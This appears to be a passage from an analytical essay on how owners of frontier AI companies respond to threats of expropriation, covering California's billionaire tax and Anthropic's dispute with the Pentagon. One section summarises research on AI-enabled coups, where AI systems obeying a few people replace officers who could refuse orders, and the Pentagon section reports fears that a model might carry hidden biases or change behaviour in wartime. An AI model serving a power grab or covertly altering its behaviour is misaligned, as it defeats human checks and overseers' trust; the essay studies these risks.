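The pension fund's result is the easiest to change. The fund should sell if it thinks the law has more than about a 22 per cent chance of passing while other investors still think 20. Once other investors are equally pessimistic, the price has already fallen and selling no longer helps. A bigger investor has more reason to campaign against the law. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly $135 billion to $160 billion, so halving the threat would be worth $7 billion to $9 billion to Amazon.

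The most important assumption about the founder is that they care only about money. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the seven co-founders own roughly equal, modest shares of the company, so control may matter more to them than to a founder with a large stake. Suppose control is worth another 100 to the founder and the law would end it. Halving the threat is then worth 15.5 to the founder instead of 5.5. If the government offered to buy the whole company at its full value, the pension fund would have no reason to object, but this founder would still pay up to 10 to halve the chance of the purchase.

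A data-centre owner can recover little of the value of an existing building, but can decide where to put the next one. Suppose a new data centre costs 100 and would be worth 112 without the threat. The threat cuts its value to 99.7, below its cost, so the owner should cancel it or build abroad. But if the law could not take effect until the owner had already earned 60 per cent of the value, the data centre would be worth about 107, and so worth building. Chips wear out and become obsolete much faster than a copper mine runs out, so a distant threat should discourage AI investment less than it discourages mining.

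None of these changes makes a coup attractive. A coup would be better than a campaign only if the founder were more than 99 per cent sure it would succeed. Even if confiscation without payment were certain and nobody would buy the shares, a coup would need about a 53 per cent chance of success to be better than losing everything.

### Objections to the comparison

Many of the earlier cases come from poorer countries whose armies were already involved in politics, which is a good reason not to apply their coup rates to the United States. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Americans are now several times richer than Argentines were then. But this difference matters little for the evidence on lawsuits, campaigns and capital flight, because owners used these in Britain,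 France and Sweden as well as in Chile and Peru.

The sample is also small. Of the sixteen cases compared earlier, only three in rich democracies (British sugar, the Swedish funds and the French nationalisations of 1981–82) have a clear "No" for coups and violence. Even if owners in such countries turned to force half the time, there would be a one in eight chance that three cases included no use of force. Other history makes a high rate much less likely. Britain nationalised coal, railways, electricity, gas and steel between 1947 and 1951 without violence from the owners, though it paid them. The cases can therefore support a rough ranking of responses, but not a precise probability for any of them.

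Another objection is that AI changes within months, while the law that nationalised Chile's copper took most of a year. This speed probably strengthens the owners for now. In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, a mining company loses its bargaining power once it has built the mine. An AI company has to build a new model every few months, and the government needs the company's staff each time. Officials who want control are therefore more likely to use quick orders, like the one in June, than a slow transfer of ownership.

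This advantage may not last, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. jhallard compares a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one that has 15 executives and largely automated research. The government can pressure 15 executives much as it does the heads of defence contractors. The government might do best to wait until companies depend less on their staff, although nobody knows how long that would take.

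International rivalry could protect owners too. The United States restricts chip exports partly to preserve a lead over Chinese AI companies. That lead was about seven months in early 2026, by jhallard's estimate, and a botched seizure could erase it. But rivalry also gives a government more reason to take control. In December 1917, during the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson took control of America's railways. The government paid the owners a rent based on their earlier profits and returned the lines in 1920. Rivalry may therefore make outright confiscation less likely and temporary control more likely.

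### Could AI replace the army officers?

Sympathetic officers were the most important condition in the earlier coups, and American AI owners have no obvious way to get them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could reduce the need for human allies. Rulers and plotters have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only a few people, that check would disappear. In the model, q would rise even without sympathetic officers.

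The possibility of using AI to seize power would affect how owners respond to expropriation only if several things were true. AI would have to be far more capable than it was when Davidson and colleagues wrote, outperforming the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power. In most of the scenarios, governments and armed forces would also have to rely on it for work that people now do. A few people would have to control the AI systems, with no staff, auditors or officials able to stop them. Those people would also have to be willing to use the systems against an elected government, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many would be.

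AI has improved a lot since April 2025, but the American armed forces still depend on people who can disobey an unlawful order. Most shareholders, including the pension fund, would have no such control over the AI systems anyway. The argument applies mainly to founders and senior executives, whether or not their property is threatened. The model is also of little use for predicting what someone who wants power for its own sake would do, because it counts only the value of the holding.

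Davidson and colleagues are just as worried about heads of state and military officials. They think the danger of a coup is much greater if a single project develops all the most advanced AI, and they advise governments to avoid this unless they need it to reduce other risks. They also recommend independent audits and buying military AI from several suppliers. A nationalisation that merged the leading companies could therefore remove the risk of a coup by their owners but increase the risk of one by the officials who took over.

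## What AI owners have done under threat so far

The owners of frontier AI companies have faced threats to their money and control, but not yet a serious attempt at expropriation. Their responses to these smaller threats are some evidence of how they would respond to a larger one. Rich owners lobby routinely, so an act counts here as a reaction only if it came after a threat and would have made little sense without it.

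| Act | Type of response | Reaction to a threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's founders leave California | Capital flight | Yes, to a tax |
| Billionaires pay for a campaign and two rival ballot measures | Public campaign | Yes, to a tax |
| Meta's founder agrees to stay and prepares to pay | Compliance | Yes, to a tax |
| OpenAI proposes giving the government shares | Bargaining | Partly |
| Palantir's chief executive warns other executives | Alliance with the government | Partly |
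| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms and sues | Lawful resistance | Yes, to compelled supply and a ban |
| AI companies and investors fund election campaigns | Alliance with politicians | Mostly no |
| Anthropic circulates a draft federal law | Lobbying | Mostly no |
| The start-up Manus moves from China to Singapore | Capital flight | Unclear |

There is no public evidence that AI owners have stripped their companies of assets or supported violence.

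### California's billionaire tax

The best-measured case is California's Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the net worth of every billionaire who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Most of the money would have gone to health care. Voters rejected the measure in November 2026, by 52.9 to 47.1 per cent in the count of 9 November, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

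A tax like this is a much weaker threat than expropriation. The billionaires would have kept 95 per cent of their wealth, and they could escape the tax by moving to another American state without moving their companies. But it threatened several people who control frontier AI companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

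### Who left

Six billionaires reportedly left California before the residence date (Munis 2026, *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*). Page, Brin and the Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel went to Miami. The car-loan magnate Don Hankey moved to Las Vegas, and Travis Kalanick, who used to run Uber, moved to Texas. The sixth was the film director Steven Spielberg, whose representative said he had long planned to live nearer his family in New York.

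These six made up about 3 per cent of the state's 214 billionaires, but they would have paid $27 billion, more than a quarter of the $100 billion that the tax's sponsors expected it to raise. Page would have owed $13 billion and Brin about $12 billion.

The richest had the most reason to leave, because the tax grows with wealth while the difficulty of moving barely does. If the tax had a 50% chance of passing, leaving would save someone worth $2 billion an expected $50 million, and Page an expected $6.5 billion. Page also kept his Google shares when he moved, so his m in the earlier model was close to 1.

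Moving from California to Florida would not let an owner avoid a federal law. The departures show that some AI owners will move to another state to protect their money, but are weak evidence that the same people would leave the United States.

Zuckerberg reportedly moved out as well, but only after 1 January, so he would still have owed roughly $10 billion. Newsweek reports that in October Meta revealed he had promised to live in California for eight years unless something important and unexpected happened. In return, Meta would give him non-voting shares so that he could raise the money for the tax and keep his voting power. Leaving could no longer save him from the tax, so he arranged to pay it with the least loss of power, as the earlier model predicts of a founder who values control as well as money.

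### What the departures cost

Economists disagreed about how much the tax would have raised. Newsweek cites a Hoover Institution paper that estimated about $30 billion and a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper that estimated about $100 billion. The Hoover Institution is a research centre at Stanford University that generally favours low taxes, and one of the measure's drafters helped to write the NBER paper.

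The departures explain less than half of the gap. California's billionaires own a little over $2 trillion, and 5 per cent of that is about $100 billion. The Hoover paper found that nearly 30 per cent of the wealth the tax would have covered had already left the state, which lowers the figure to about $70 billion. The other $40 billion of the gap comes from the paper's assumptions that more billionaires would find ways to avoid the tax and that the courts might not uphold all of it. Nobody can check those assumptions now that the tax has failed.

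The two papers also disagreed about later years. The Hoover paper counted the income tax that California would lose when billionaires left and concluded that the state would end up $38.9 billion worse off, which implies a loss of about $69 billion in future income tax. But *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years* (Bove 2026) reports the NBER paper's finding that the state's billionaires paid only $4.1 billion in state income tax the previous year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the state would have to lose about half of that revenue every year for ever to lose $69 billion in today's money.

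The people who left may also have been paying relatively little state income tax. According to Bove, the four richest Californians have paid an average of 0.07 per cent of their wealth a year since 2019, about a third of the rate for billionaires as a group. If that rate applies to Page and Brin, who were together worth about $500 billion, their departure costs the state around $350 million a year. California would therefore lose far more of the one-off tax than of its regular income.

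The number of billionaires in the state rose from 239 in January to 253 in May by the NBER paper's count, which is higher than Munis's. The tax's opponents still based their main argument on the six departures. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, warned that the measure would drive away the people whose income tax the state budget relies on.

### The campaign against the tax

The billionaires who stayed, and some who had left, paid for the campaign against the tax. The main opposition committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Brin gave nearly a third of it. Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters.

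The committee's money came to only about a third of 1 per cent of the $100 billion at stake in the tax. Brin's $100 million was worth spending if it cut his chance of paying $12 billion by one percentage point. He had already moved, but he may have worried that tax officials would dispute the date, since ABC News reported that he and Page had only started to cut their ties with the state.

The committee also backed two measures of its own, Propositions 41 and 42, both written to conflict with the tax. According to Newsweek, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office warned that judges might block the tax, even if voters approved it, if one of these measures got more "yes" votes. In the count of 9 November, Proposition 42 had about 450,000 more "yes" votes than the tax, so this second defence might well have spared the owners from paying.

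Proposition 42 will also make another wealth tax harder to pass. It bans new state taxes on personal property (including business holdings, financial assets and intellectual property) and most retroactive taxes. The Associated Press announced on 13 November that the measure was set to pass, leading by 2.6 points with about 96 per cent of votes counted (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026). The ban is in the state constitution, but a simple majority of voters can amend the constitution again, and the tax's supporters say they may return in 2028. Nor does the ban bind Congress, so it would not protect anyone from the Sanders bill.

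Like Peru's bankers in 1987, the billionaires let more popular groups speak for them. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires provided $159 million for Proposition 42. Its public supporters included firefighters' and police unions, and its advertisements presented it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, usually allies of the Democrats, opposed the tax because they worried about the state budget and how the tax revenue would be divided.

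It is hard to tell how many votes the money changed. An October poll by the University of California, Berkeley found that 45 per cent of registered voters favoured the tax, 43 per cent opposed it and 12 per cent were undecided. If nobody else changed their mind, undecided voters would have had to split almost five to one against the tax to produce the final result. But not all registered voters vote. About seven in ten voters aged 65 and over opposed the tax, and older people vote more reliably than the young, most of whom supported it. Newsom's opposition probably mattered too.

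### Offering shares

The threats to the companies themselves were less advanced, and so were the responses. Sam Altman proposed stakes of 5 per cent, which Moon says would go to American sovereign funds. OpenAI would give up shares worth $42.5 billion at its $850 billion valuation.

In the earlier model, an AI owner with a 20 per cent chance of losing 55 per cent of a holding to a law like the Sanders bill would keep 89 per cent of it on average. Giving away 5 per cent leaves only 95 per cent to protect, so the gift pays only if it cuts the chance of the harsher law to about 11 per cent or less. A campaign that cost 1 per cent of the holding and halved the original 20 per cent chance would be a better investment.

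Altman wanted the other companies to give up shares too, which would stop them from benefiting from OpenAI's gift without making their own. By early July Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the White House. A small gift can also lead to larger demands, as South African companies found after their early share sales to black investors.

OpenAI's offer was only partly a reaction to the threat of losing more. In April 2026, two months before President Trump raised the idea of government stakes and Senator Sanders introduced his bill, the company proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans a share in the profits from AI. A government that owned part of OpenAI would also lose money if it damaged the company, and might be more willing to rescue it.

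Alex Karp's warnings about nationalisation had a similar purpose. In March he argued that technology companies would bring it on themselves if they took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the armed forces. He was in effect advising them to become more useful to the government. His company, Palantir, already earns much of its revenue from government contracts, so he would probably have said something like this even without any threat to his own shares. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, instead spoke out against public ownership.

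### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic came closer than any other AI company to being forced to supply its model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the military banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

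The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, because one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

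Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. He did not use the Defense Production Act. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sinclair similarly made its own agreement with Mexico in 1940 while the other oil companies held out. Both cases show how a competitor can gain when another owner refuses to agree.

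Even so, the two sides kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

The Pentagon argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, wrote that the company might build hidden biases into Claude or change how it behaved during a war. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that the company had expected officials to call it for permission to make exceptions to its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a broader argument in a statement from the institute. He said a company may turn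 down the government's business, but it cannot expect to be part of military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to control military decisions and had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. It also gave evidence that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Lin found that the government had not rebutted this. She suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

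In the second case, by contrast, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that its contract allowed. The decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the department.

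On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

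So far, Anthropic has kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Its main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, which is tiny compared with the $16.8 billion that customers paid it in the third quarter of 2026. The wider ban was far more dangerous. Anthropic told the court that the ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns. The lawsuits' most valuable result was probably the order of 26 March, which suspended the ban less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced it.

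This was a fight over control rather than ownership, since nobody tried to take Anthropic's shares. The company gave up some revenue to keep a say in how the military used its model. That is some evidence that its leaders would resist being forced to supply it even if the government paid well, though they were also defending a moral position that other owners might not share. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, as did trade associations whose members feared the same treatment.

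### Election money and a draft law

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that raised about $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI instead of stricter state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that favours stronger safeguards.

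Most of this was ordinary lobbying. Leading the Future started in August 2025, ten months before Trump and Sanders made their proposals. The companies also funded campaigns on opposite sides of the regulation debate. If they had feared for their property, they would have had good reason to work together, as California's billionaires did. The money could still help against expropriation later, because a politician elected with AI investors' help is unlikely to vote to take half of their shares.

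Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law is a less clear case. In October 2026 Politico published the draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause may be partly a reaction to June, when officials restricted Anthropic's own models without going to a judge. Much of the rest, including rules for outside evaluators and a section overriding some state laws, covers issues that AI companies were lobbying on long before anyone threatened to take their property.

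### Manus

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, is the clearest example of an AI company that moved to another country. Its founders started it in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The founders may have moved mainly to reach American investors and customers, so it is unclear whether they were reacting to any threat from Beijing.

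China's commerce ministry began reviewing the sale of Manus in January 2026 to see whether it broke Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March officials reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China, and in April Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal. Manus was much easier to move than a frontier AI company, because it built its product largely on other companies' models and did not need huge data centres of its own. But Beijing could still intervene after Manus had moved its headquarters out of China, because the founders were Chinese citizens and the technology had come from China.
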